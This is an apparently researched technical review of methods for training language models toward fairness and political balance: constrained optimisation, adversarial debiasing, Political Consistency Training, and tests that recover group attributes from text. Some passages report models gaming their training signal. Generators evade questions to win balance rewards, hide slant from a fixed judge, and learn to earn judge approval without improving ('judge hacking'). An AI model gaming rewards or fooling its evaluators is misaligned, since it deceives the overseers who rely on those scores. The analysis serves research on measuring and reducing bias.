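A trainer who already has a limit in mind can build it into the objective. The problem becomes to minimise the task loss subject to the leak staying at or below some level ε, and λ turns into a Lagrange multiplier, which the program updates after each step:

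$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{leak}-\varepsilon)\big).$$

λ rises while the text leaks more than the limit allows and falls when it leaks less, which gives the task more weight in the generator's training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this method as the standard way to train language models under safety constraints.

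Suppose the gap in the example with the phrase is limited to 0.1. λ then settles at 0.3 if the program penalises the gap itself, and at 1.5 if it penalises the squared gap. The generator ends up at 65% and 55% either way, so the trainer no longer has to work out what λ means in a given system.

The step size η needs some care. Suppose the generator adapts fully between updates and λ multiplies the plain gap. With η = 0.5, λ rises from 0 to 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625, and converges to 0.3. With η = 2, λ jumps to 0.6, falls, and then alternates between 0.2 and 0.4 indefinitely, while the gap alternates between 0.2 and 0.

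To compare how precisely the two settings must be chosen, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for the constrained method. No fixed weight produced an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. As step sizes, 15 of the 20 worked. The constrained model was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer grid might have contained a good fixed weight, but finding one takes repeated training. In another of their experiments, the search for a suitable weight took seven full runs, while the constraint added at most about 5% to the time of one run.

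#### Can a constraint do what no fixed weight can?

Lu et al. and Ramirez et al. make the stronger claim that a fixed weight can miss good solutions entirely. The following invented scores for three possible generators illustrate this.

| | Task loss | Leak | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11 | 13.5 |
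| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

B is on the frontier, but no value of λ selects it, because it beats A only when λ is above 1.2 and beats C only when λ is below 0.8. Limiting the leak to 5 would select B.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) prove a result that seems to contradict this. They want a model to express different perspectives in prescribed proportions, and they limit how far its mix may deviate from them. For any limit that has some effect and allows at least a little deviation, they show that a finite penalty weight gives the same best solution as the constraint. The two results are compatible because the proof assumes the model can give any probability to any reply. Such a model could write like A half the time and like C the other half, for a task loss of 5 and a leak of at most 5, which beats B. Real networks can't always reach such mixtures,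 so constraints keep an advantage in practice, though probably a smaller one than the table suggests.

In the proof, the right weight depends on the prompt, which matters more for a text generator. Training with one weight for all prompts therefore enforces the target strictly on some questions and loosely on others. Like the squared penalty, a finite weight also never reaches the target exactly. For example, if the model would otherwise express two views 90% and 10% of the time, and an even split is the target, the solution is 75% and 25% when the target and the original mix are weighted equally. In two trial runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other.

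#### What can go wrong with a constraint

In adversarial debiasing, the program that adjusts λ uses the adversary to estimate the leak, meaning how much the text reveals about the group. When the generator starts hiding the group in a way the adversary can't yet detect, the estimated leak drops below the limit and λ falls, although the text still reveals the group. When the adversary learns to detect the new pattern, λ rises again. Adversarial training already oscillates, and this adds a second source of oscillation. Updating λ less often and basing it on a freshly trained classifier partly fixes the problem.

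Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping the updates when they oscillate, for instance with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty. *CSPO* (2026) warns that in reinforcement learning this can make λ grow too aggressively and often needs careful tuning for each task. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the usual guarantees for Lagrangian training hold only for an average over many versions of the model, which nobody can deploy. It proposes a fixed weight on only the leak above the limit, $\lambda\max(0,\text{leak}-\varepsilon)$. In the phrase example with a limit of 0.1 on the gap, every λ from 0.3 upwards gives a gap of exactly 0.1, so a trainer can choose a large value as long as training remains stable.

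For a mild preference, such as a slightly more even tone, a fixed weight and a short sweep are adequate, and Ramirez and colleagues agree that a hard limit would draw too sharp a line there. A hard limit is better suited to an actual requirement. With a limit, a λ that never stops growing is often a sign that the generator can't meet it, and a fixed weight provides no such warning. If replies about women have to contain "she" and the classifier can read the pronouns, no setting will bring the leak near zero without ruining the replies. The trainer should then change what the classifier sees or which differences count, and add a separate limit on factual errors so that the generator can't meet the first limit by introducing them.

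## Rewarding political balance without rewarding evasive answers

The easiest way to defeat an ideology classifier is to say nothing definite. When a user asks about the minimum wage, the generator can reply that the issue is complex and reasonable people disagree. That reply fits almost any political topic and doesn't indicate a side, so the classifier assigns each side a probability of 50%. A useful answer needs specific facts, some of which appear more often in one side's writing, so it receives a larger penalty.

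Rewarding balance can favor empty answers even when the generator has no political lean. Suppose each specific statement moves the classifier's raw score by 0.5, to the left or right at random. After $n$ statements, the score will typically be about $0.5\sqrt{n}$ away from zero. For ten statements that is 1.6, which means the classifier assigns one side a probability of 83%. The reward that Liu, Jia and colleagues used for GPT-2 would give this answer 0.19, while an answer with no specific statements would get the maximum, 0.69.

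Several recent definitions of neutrality count evasion as a fault. Timoneda classes non-committal answers as refusals, and Stray and colleagues note that a refusal can be free of slant and still fail to win approval from both sides. Under the stricter, expert-written standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), refusing to engage with a requested perspective is a failure of neutrality, and an appeal to "nuance" is acceptable only if the content is genuinely complex. But a strict test after training doesn't help if the generator has learned to evade throughout training, so the reward has to penalise evasion too.

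### Paired prompts and two metrics

Political Consistency Training, which Phan and colleagues published in May 2026, builds that penalty into the reward. It targets covert bias, meaning uneven treatment that is hard to notice in any single answer. For example, when asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 gave a ten-part list of harms, from abuse cover-ups to authoritarianism. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and gave a shorter critique that mostly blamed particular governments, movements and interpretations.

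To measure this, Phan and colleagues paired 50 left-coded subjects with 50 right-coded ones, for example Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, gun control with Second Amendment rights, and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel. They put each subject into five templates, including "Argue that X is good" and "Tell me how good X is", and repeated each template with "bad", "right" and "wrong" in place of "good", which produced 1,000 pairs of prompts.

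A grading model scores the answers in two ways. For Sentiment Consistency, it compares both answers in a pair and rates the bias in their rhetoric as none, slight or frequent. Its instructions describe 38 techniques, such as burying an inconvenient fact in the middle of a paragraph, or writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Refusals, moralising and heavy caveats all lower the rating.

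The second name is misleading because the metric is an average and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that fully helped the left and refused to help the right would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both. Sentiment Consistency should detect the first model's bias, since its grader is given both answers.

Either metric alone is easy to satisfy. A model can use the same rhetoric for every subject by being equally cautious about all of them, and it can be consistently helpful by arguing fiercely for whatever the user requests. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, comes close to the cautious extreme. It had the highest Sentiment Consistency (48.6%) and the lowest Helpfulness Consistency (24.4%) of the frontier models in the study. GPT-5 scored 42.6% and 86.8% on the same metrics, so a model doesn't have to give up most of one to get the other.

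A perfect score isn't the right goal, because some of the paired subjects aren't comparable. One pair is systemic racism and rugged individualism. Few people in either party would defend systemic racism under that name, so a fair writer would treat the two subjects differently.

### Multiplying the rewards

The training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which a language model narrowed to about 500 with a clear left–right divide in American or Western politics. Half of the roughly 1,000 training prompts ask for an overview ("Tell me about X") and are meant to train the model to be balanced. The other half ask for one side ("Tell me how good X is" or "how bad") and are meant to train it to be helpful.

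For each overview topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, called anchors. Its instructions were to act as a secret left-wing activist for one and a secret right-wing activist for the other, while appearing neutral and making no false claims. During training, Gemini also acted as the judge. It compared the generator's answer with the two anchors and gave it a bias score from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor). The midpoint, 3, earns the most:

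$$r_{\text{bias}}(1),\dots,r_{\text{bias}}(5)=1,\;2,\;4,\;2,\;1.$$

The judge gives a helpfulness score as well. An answer gets 0 if it is broken, or if it recites facts without weighing them. It gets 1 if it has real detail but ends with an empty phrase such as "the debate continues", and 2 if it gives specific evidence and commits to a conclusion. These scores are worth 0, 1 and 3. The reward is the product

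$$r=r_{\text{bias}}\times r_{\text{help}}.$$

A slanted answer to "Tell me about the minimum wage" might cite real studies, nearly all of which found job losses. An evasive answer might say only that the minimum wage is a legal floor on pay and that people disagree about it, or it might summarise studies from both sides and conclude only that the debate continues. A balanced and useful answer summarises the same studies and concludes, for example, that the risk to jobs depends on how high the minimum is compared with local wages. The table also includes a milder version of the slanted answer.

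| Answer | Bias reward | Helpfulness reward | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly slanted, useful | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Mildly slanted, useful | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Evasive, empty | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Evasive, detailed but no conclusion | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Balanced and useful | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |

Both methods rank the balanced answer first, but the choice between them matters early in training, when the generator may not yet write any answers that are both balanced and useful. Suppose it writes one of each of the other four kinds. Phan and colleagues trained with GRPO, which normalises the rewards within such a group. With added rewards, the four answers get normalised scores of −1, 1, −1 and 1, so training encourages the detailed evasion as much as the mildly slanted answer. With multiplied rewards, they get −0.12, 1.27, −1.50 and 0.35. Training then strongly discourages the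 empty answer and mainly encourages the mildly slanted one, which would be the best answer if it were less slanted.

Adding rewards together also risks neglecting some of them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO tends to optimize whichever reward varies most between answers and ignore the rest. In one of the paper's tests, the model made translations more readable while neglecting whether they matched the original.

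The idea of multiplying came from safety training at OpenAI. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplied the two, so a dangerous answer scored zero however helpful it was. The political version is more lenient toward slanted answers. Its bias reward never falls below 1, so a strongly slanted answer still gets 3 points if it is useful, while an empty answer gets zero.

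Multiplying the rewards doesn't entirely remove the trade-off weight λ, because the spacing between the helpfulness values still matters. Making every helpfulness reward ten times larger would change nothing after GRPO's normalisation, but if the top one were 2 instead of 3, the mildly slanted answer would earn 4, the same as the detailed evasion. A trainer could also discourage evasion with a weighted sum. Doubling the helpfulness reward before adding gives totals of 7, 8, 4, 6 and 10. This puts both evasive answers last, but it means that even the strongly slanted answer beats the detailed evasion.

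It is debatable whether an answer without a conclusion deserves so little credit. In Stray and colleagues' study, the balanced answer that both sides approved of ended with only a sentence about tradeoffs, so this judge would probably classify it as fence-sitting. A conclusion about the minimum wage can follow from evidence, but one about abortion depends largely on values, and many people don't want a chatbot to give them a verdict. The judge's instructions allow a qualified conclusion that weighs several considerations, which reduces the conflict.

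For prompts that request one side, the judge scores only helpfulness, and scores from 0 to 5 earn rewards of −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2, respectively. A refusal receives −2, and even a long answer made up of generic claims receives −0.5. The top score requires a measured tone and some engagement with strong counterarguments, so an answer that uses hyperbole such as "catastrophic" cannot earn it.

### What the training achieved

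Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the rewards and GPT-5.5 graded the results, so the generator couldn't do well just by learning Gemini's quirks. The last column of the table comes from Anthropic's test of opposing requests, which uses different prompts from those in training.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
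|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The small trained model beat much larger ones on every measure, and it did so without evading questions. On Anthropic's test, its refusals fell from 4% to zero, and the share of its answers that mentioned opposing views rose slightly, from 39% to 43%. Much bias remains, however. If a pair with slight bias counts as half, a Sentiment Consistency of 61.5% means that between 38.5% and 77% of pairs still showed some bias.

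The size of the improvement depends on the grader. Three other models regraded the answers and put the trained model's Sentiment Consistency at 59.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), 56.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 45.2% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The gain over the original model ranged from about 25 to 41 points and was largest when GPT-5.5 graded. All four graders ranked the trained model first among those they compared. Claude scored the trained model's helpfulness at 96.5%, slightly higher than GPT-5.5 did. This agreement is reassuring because Anthropic had found that GPT-5 sometimes passed evasive answers that Claude marked down.

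#### Training each half alone

Training for both balance and helpfulness appears to be necessary. Phan and colleagues report that training for balance alone pushed the model towards hedging, refusals and both-sides framing. They also found that training for helpfulness alone made it commit uncritically to whatever stance the prompt requested, and the covert bias remained. In the Center for AI Safety's summary of the work, they describe the result of helpfulness training alone as exaggerated, manipulative arguments "for all subjects equally".

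The paper describes these outcomes without giving scores, so it is hard to judge how far either model drifted. It is also unclear whether the run for balance alone kept the multiplied helpfulness score. If it did, multiplying wasn't enough to prevent evasion, which is plausible because a detailed answer with no conclusion still earns 4 points, more than a strongly slanted one.

#### A system prompt instead of training

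A developer could try to get the same result by asking for it in the prompt. Anthropic publishes the instructions on even-handedness that it gives Claude in its chat app. When Phan and colleagues added them to prompts for Claude Opus 4.7, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%.

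Part of that loss probably comes from how helpfulness is defined. The instructions tell Claude to end any one-sided piece with opposing perspectives, and the grader marks an answer down for discussing them at length. A reader who wanted a debate speech would also want the opposing views kept short, but one who wanted to understand the issue might prefer the longer answer. These instructions didn't improve both metrics, but others might.

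### Lopsided anchors and other limits

The reward defines balance as the midpoint between two anchors, so Phan and colleagues warn that lopsided anchors would produce a lopsided model. To check for this, they had a judge compare the anchors in each pair. In 97.6% of Gemini's pairs, the anchors differed enough to be usable, and Gemini's anchors were almost never slanted the wrong way. Only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's pairs were usable, so it would have been a poor choice.

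This check doesn't show that the two anchors are equally far from the centre, because the judge can easily tell a subtle left anchor from a heavy-handed right one. Phan and colleagues suggest that people could write and label the anchors instead, but they haven't tested this. Readers from both parties could also rate how slanted each anchor is, which would test the distance directly.

The training covers American and Western politics, and its midpoints may not suit users elsewhere. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. They then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own supporting and opposing ones. Of the systematic variation, 62% involved the language of the prompt and only 12% involved the choice of model. The shifts between languages also differed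 by topic, so a trainer couldn't correct for them with a fixed adjustment for each language.

In the same study, about 88% of the variation occurred within the same model, language and topic, mostly because of prompt wording. Anchors may well vary as much, which is a reason for caution about using only one on each side. Averaging several anchors per side would give a steadier midpoint, but the judge would have to read more text for every answer.

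Another limit is that every training conversation has only one question and one answer. A user who mentions a political opinion early in a long conversation might get different help later, as users did in Timoneda's tests, and this training never penalises that difference.

Even a perfectly measured midpoint might not be the right target. Training moved Qwen's policy preferences towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. But Phan and colleagues write that the midpoint on an issue "is not necessarily the consensus position". They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate before recommending a policy. On some issues, such a group might recommend a policy well to one side of the midpoint.

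### A judge that never learns

Political Consistency Training resembles adversarial debiasing, since one model writes and another penalises slant, but it isn't a min-max game. The generator's weights θ are the only ones that change. For the overview prompts, training solves

$$\max_\theta\;E\big[r_{\text{bias}}(y)\times r_{\text{help}}(y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the generator's answer, and the judge that computes the rewards stays the same throughout. It is a fixed judge, like the classifier that rewarded GPT-2, with a much better understanding of text.

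If the generator produces a kind of slant that the judge misses, training won't correct it. Grading with a different company's model is only a partial safeguard. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites maths experiments in which models learned to get a judge's approval without becoming more accurate, and their errors also fooled other companies' judges.

Earning the top reward is also a weaker guarantee than defeating the best possible adversary, because a bias score of 3 covers a range of answers. A generator that leaned very slightly left on every topic could earn the top reward each time, but a classifier trained on thousands of its answers might detect the pattern.

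A trainer could turn the paired prompts into a min-max game by training an adversary to identify which answers came from left-coded prompts, with the subjects' names masked. The adversary would keep learning as the generator changed, which should expose forms of bias that aren't among the 38 techniques. But it would also learn that Obama expanded health insurance and Reagan cut taxes, and training would then push the generator to leave out both facts. A fixed judge can follow written instructions about which differences are legitimate. For political text, that is probably more useful than the guarantee, provided people regularly check the judge's scores.

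### Training on labelled slant

Slanted text can also serve as training material. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (August 2026) trained a model only on slanted answers, each labeled with its slant. When they later used the model, they gave it the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. The hope is that the model learns to connect the slant with the label, and then draws on its general knowledge of what "unbiased" means to produce answers without a slant.

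Harris and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write answers from four perspectives: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. Answers labeled progressive were strong for progressive requests and weak for conservative ones, and answers labeled conservative were the reverse. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 6,300 of these answers, without a judge or a reward. For comparison, they trained one version on the same answers without labels and another with the labels shuffled. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded all the versions on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of opposing requests. The last column below is the average gap in hedging between the two answers in a pair, with each answer rated from 1 to 5.

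| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Even-handedness | Refusals | Gap in hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slanted training | 82.0% | 8.7% | – |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% | 1.67 |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% | 1.69 |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% | 1.31 |

Correct labels raised even-handedness by 15 points compared with no labels. Shuffled labels did no better than no labels, so the gain came from the labels' content rather than the extra text in the prompt. The model almost never refused, so the gain didn't come from evasion either.

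But the original model, which had seen none of the slanted answers, did much better than all three. The labels undid just under half of the damage from the slanted training. The method therefore makes sense for a developer who has only slanted data, but there is no reason to use it on a model that is already fairly even-handed. Political Consistency Training raised a different model's score from the same starting point of 82% to 98%. The two studies used different graders, and Amayuelas and colleagues found that changing the grader alone could move even-handedness on the same answers from 85.9% to 97.2%. But the difference in graders wouldn't explain why Political Consistency Training improved on its starting point while the labels left their model well below it.

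Harris and colleagues caution that the same family of models wrote the training answers and graded the results, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style. This is less of a problem for the 15-point gain than it might seem, because all three trained versions learned from Claude's writing. Reliability is a more practical worry. The method failed in three of nine runs on arithmetic, where labels described how easily the evaluator would accept a wrong answer.

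Political Consistency Training tries to make balance the default, so the model needs no special label in use. Evaluation-Conditioned Training also trains the model to write slanted answers on request. The model's balance then depends on the "UNBIASED" label, and anyone who can change that label to "STRONG_PROGRESSIVE" can bring the slant back.

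## Testing whether the group or side can still be recovered

A generator's text may still reveal the group or side even when it fools the adversary or fixed judge the generator trained against. The test should therefore use a new classifier, trained to predict the group or side from that text.

### A fooled adversary and a fresh attacker

Elazar and Goldberg showed how far an adversary's accuracy and an attacker's can differ. They used two collections of tweets. One came with estimates of each writer's race, based on location and wording, and they kept only tweets where the estimate was more than 80% confident. The other gave the gender and age group of 436 Twitter users, which annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. The researchers deleted emojis and mentions of other users from the tweets. The main task was then to predict either whether a tweet's emoji had been positive or negative, or whether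 the tweet had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the correct answer gave no hint of the group and guessing would be right half the time.

An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers. A small network used that list for the main task, and an adversary used it to predict the group, with gradient reversal between the adversary and the encoder. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained an attacker on its output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and was trained on the same 166,000 tweets, so its only advantage was a fixed encoder.

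For race and the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the attacker's was 56.0% on the same 10,000 tweets. The attacker reached 59.7% on another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. The other combinations gave similar results, with the adversary always within four points of 50%.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without / with adversary |
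|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage about race on the emoji task, but only about a sixth of the leakage about gender. Judging by the adversary's score, the training appeared to have removed nearly all of the leakage in both cases.

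The leakage behind the 56% accuracy was concentrated in some of the tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment from ten random starting points and trained an attacker each time. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 of the 10,000 tweets, and they were right about 776 of those, or 82%. Words in these tweets that hinted at the writer's race included "Naw" and "Bestfrand" for Black writers and "tan" for white ones.

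The words in consistently labelled tweets were also significantly rarer in the training data than the words in tweets that divided the attackers evenly. Elazar and Goldberg hypothesize that rare words appeared too seldom for training to remove their association with race. The same could happen in a text generator, where slang, names and local references are rare. But most of the information about race came from the part of the encoder that processes words in sequence, rather than from single words. The attacker scored 59.3% when the word vectors came from a leaky encoder and the rest came from a well-protected one, and 67.8% when the two were swapped.

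*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem in models that predict age. Raising the adversary's weight lowered the attacker's accuracy in most cases, but the attacker could still recover the attributes.

### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways of strengthening the adversary. The table gives results for race and the emoji task.

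| Adversary | Attacker's accuracy for race | Emoji accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 64.7% |
| One, with a hidden layer of 8,000 units instead of 300 | 57.1% | 65.0% |
| One, λ = 3 | 60.2% | 65.8% |
| One, λ = 5 | – | 50.0% |
| Two | 57.4% | 62.4% |
| Five | 54.8% | 63.8% |
| Ten | – | Could not train |

At λ = 5, performance on the emoji task itself fell to chance. Five adversaries gave the best result, but it was only 1.2 points better than with one. With 10,000 test tweets, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.4 points if the two results are treated as independent, so the improvement could be luck. In a version of the data where race and emoji were correlated, the attacker scored 60.6% after training with one adversary, 70.8% with two and 58.6% with five, which suggests that random variation in training has a large effect on the results.

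Stronger adversaries reduced leakage more for gender and age. For example, λ = 5 cut age leakage from 7.3 points to 3.2, while accuracy on the mention task fell from 72.5% to 69.0%. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed the leakage completely.

The failure with ten adversaries may have been avoidable. Elazar and Goldberg summed the adversaries' losses, so ten adversaries could influence the encoder about ten times as strongly as one. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues averaged the losses instead and trained successfully with twenty adversaries in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020).

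Stacey and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In their dataset, contradicting sentences often contain "no" or "never", so a classifier can guess the answer from the second sentence alone. It gets 67% right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer. The adversaries were trained to guess the answer this way, and the encoder was trained to prevent this. The researchers then froze the encoder, trained 20 new adversaries and reported the best score.

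| Numbers in the representation | No adversary | One | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65% | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| 512 | 65% | 52% | 45% | 44% |
| 2,048 | 66% | 62% | 58% | 53% |

Longer representations were harder to debias and needed more adversaries. This is discouraging for work on language models, since even a fairly small one such as Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

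The attackers in this table were linear, meaning they could only add up weighted evidence from each number. When Stacey and colleagues used non-linear attackers, which can also exploit combinations of numbers, much of the improvement disappeared. With 512 numbers and five linear adversaries, a linear attacker scored 44% and a non-linear one 66%. Training against non-linear adversaries lowered the non-linear attacker's score only to 60%. A tester who tried only linear attackers would have concluded that most of the bias was gone.

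Adding adversaries also helps less if they all learn the same features. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that pushes them to learn different ones. They used the same race-labelled tweets but skewed the training data, so that 80% of the tweets in one dialect were happy and 80% of those in the other were sad, and kept the test data balanced. The results below are averages over ten runs, and the gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of positive tweets that the model labelled correctly.

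| | Task accuracy | Gap between groups | Attacker, using the output | Attacker, using the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 70.1% | 85.6% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 61.5% | 84.3% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 63.2% | 85.3% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 61.1% | 84.5% |

Diverse adversaries made the model treat the groups more equally and made training more stable. But they barely affected how well an attacker could recover race, partly because most of the encoder was a frozen copy of DeepMoji, which adversarial training couldn't change. Deleting linear directions from the representation hid race better but lowered accuracy somewhat. Diverse adversaries are therefore good progress for a trainer who wants similar error rates for both groups, but they aren't enough to keep a promise to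 conceal race.

### Leakage that does not carry over to new people

An attacker can also exaggerate leakage. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the gender and age experiments, training attackers on the original Twitter sample and testing them on tweets and other texts from outside that sample. Each cell below gives the attacker's accuracy without adversarial training, then with it.

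| Test texts | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets from the original sample | 56.8% / 53.7% | 67.9% / 53.5% |
| Tweets by 100 new people | 50.9% / 52.6% | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% / 50.0% | 50.6% / 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% / 49.3% | 51.0% / 50.3% |

Most of the leakage disappeared outside the original sample. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned accidental patterns in one set of tweets, which would not bias a model's decisions about new people. They also asked 28 people to guess the writer's gender from the tweets the attackers had labelled most confidently, and the average ratings for men and women didn't differ significantly.

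This is a good reason to test attackers on new people and new kinds of text, but it isn't evidence that adversarial training worked, because the attackers also failed on new people when the network had received none. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and the age attacker still reached 55.1% on blogs. Someone could also collect labelled texts from the new setting and train a new attacker on them, which would test whether any clues exist there rather than whether the old ones still work.

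### Recovering the group from generated text

The attackers described so far used a network's representations or its yes-or-no predictions. Readers of a chatbot's answers have only the text, but deleting the obvious clues from it may not be enough to hide the group or side.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles that contained no names, genders or ethnicities. They combined each profile with 40 names, split evenly by gender and between German and Turkish names, for a total of 1,200 résumés per model. They then deleted the names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles, so that "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater". Their attacker used only word frequencies. They tested it on résumés from profiles it hadn't trained on and averaged the results over 30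 random splits.

| Model that wrote the résumés | Attacker's accuracy for gender | Attacker's accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.6% | 50.0% |

Chance accuracy was 50%. For the GPT and Gemini résumés, the attacker needed only five to seven words on average. The most useful was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which appeared more in the résumés with women's names. GPT's résumés for men more often used "Fachmann", the masculine equivalent. The cleaning step had merged "Fachmann" with the feminine "Fachfrau" but not with "Fachkraft", so the choice of word still revealed gender. Merging all three would probably lower the attacker's accuracy, although another attacker might find a different pair.

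"Fachkraft" isn't an insult, and a human recruiter would probably never notice the pattern, but a screening program trained on past hiring decisions might still use the word as a proxy for gender. Leininger and colleagues caution that their result shows only that such discrimination is possible.

The results for ethnicity are less reassuring than they look, because a more flexible attacker might have scored above 50%. The attacker used only single words, and Leininger and colleagues chose the simplest version that performed about as well as the best one. That choice makes the useful words easy to identify, but it also tends to discard words that are only weakly predictive.

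A simple attacker can also detect differences in subject matter. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) had four open models act out everyday situations, such as a talk with a landlord or a doctor. One person in each situation was described as queer, as explicitly not queer (a "straight man", for example) or only as a man, woman or person. They removed all identity terms from the replies and trained a classifier on word counts to predict which of the three kinds of label the prompt had used.

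When Google's Gemma talked to a friend or played one, the classifier recognised 94% of the queer cases, 83% of the explicitly non-queer cases and 76% of the rest. The average was 84%, far above the 33% expected from guessing. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in conversations about housing, the figures were 85%, 38% and 33%, an average of 52%. The average is a safer measure than the queer figure alone because 20 of the 32 identity phrases were queer, so a classifier that favoured the most common label would recognise most queer cases even if it had learned very little.

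The most telling words included "pronouns", "transition" and "inclusive". Queer characters often discussed discrimination or conflict over their identity in situations where other characters discussed work or holiday plans. Queer patients' conversations with doctors were disproportionately about sexual health or medical transition. These differences are much closer to what people usually mean by bias than a preference for "Fachkraft" is, but an attacker's accuracy doesn't show which kind of difference it has detected, so the tester has to examine the words.

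Ghosal and colleagues also asked people who identified as LGBTQ+ to guess from redacted texts whether a character was queer, with three readers for each text. A statistical model of their answers indicated that 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of those from Meta's Llama 3.3 contained a clear signal, which readers almost always recognised. If readers guessed at random on the rest, they would have identified about 69% of Gemma's queer texts and 87% of Llama's. The word-counting classifier identified 94% of the queer texts from each model, so it probably picked up patterns that readers missed.

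### A political lean that depends on the test

Political tests often measure which way a model leans, and the result can depend heavily on the questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested language models on Swiss politics in two ways. One test used Smartvote, an online voter questionnaire about policies such as a national minimum wage, to compare the answers of 66 models with those of 184 elected members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with parties on the left and least with those on the right.

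Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the German summaries. The other eight mostly voted closest to parties in the centre. On the questionnaire, they agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with the Social Democrats 22 points less than with Die Mitte. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its position on the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

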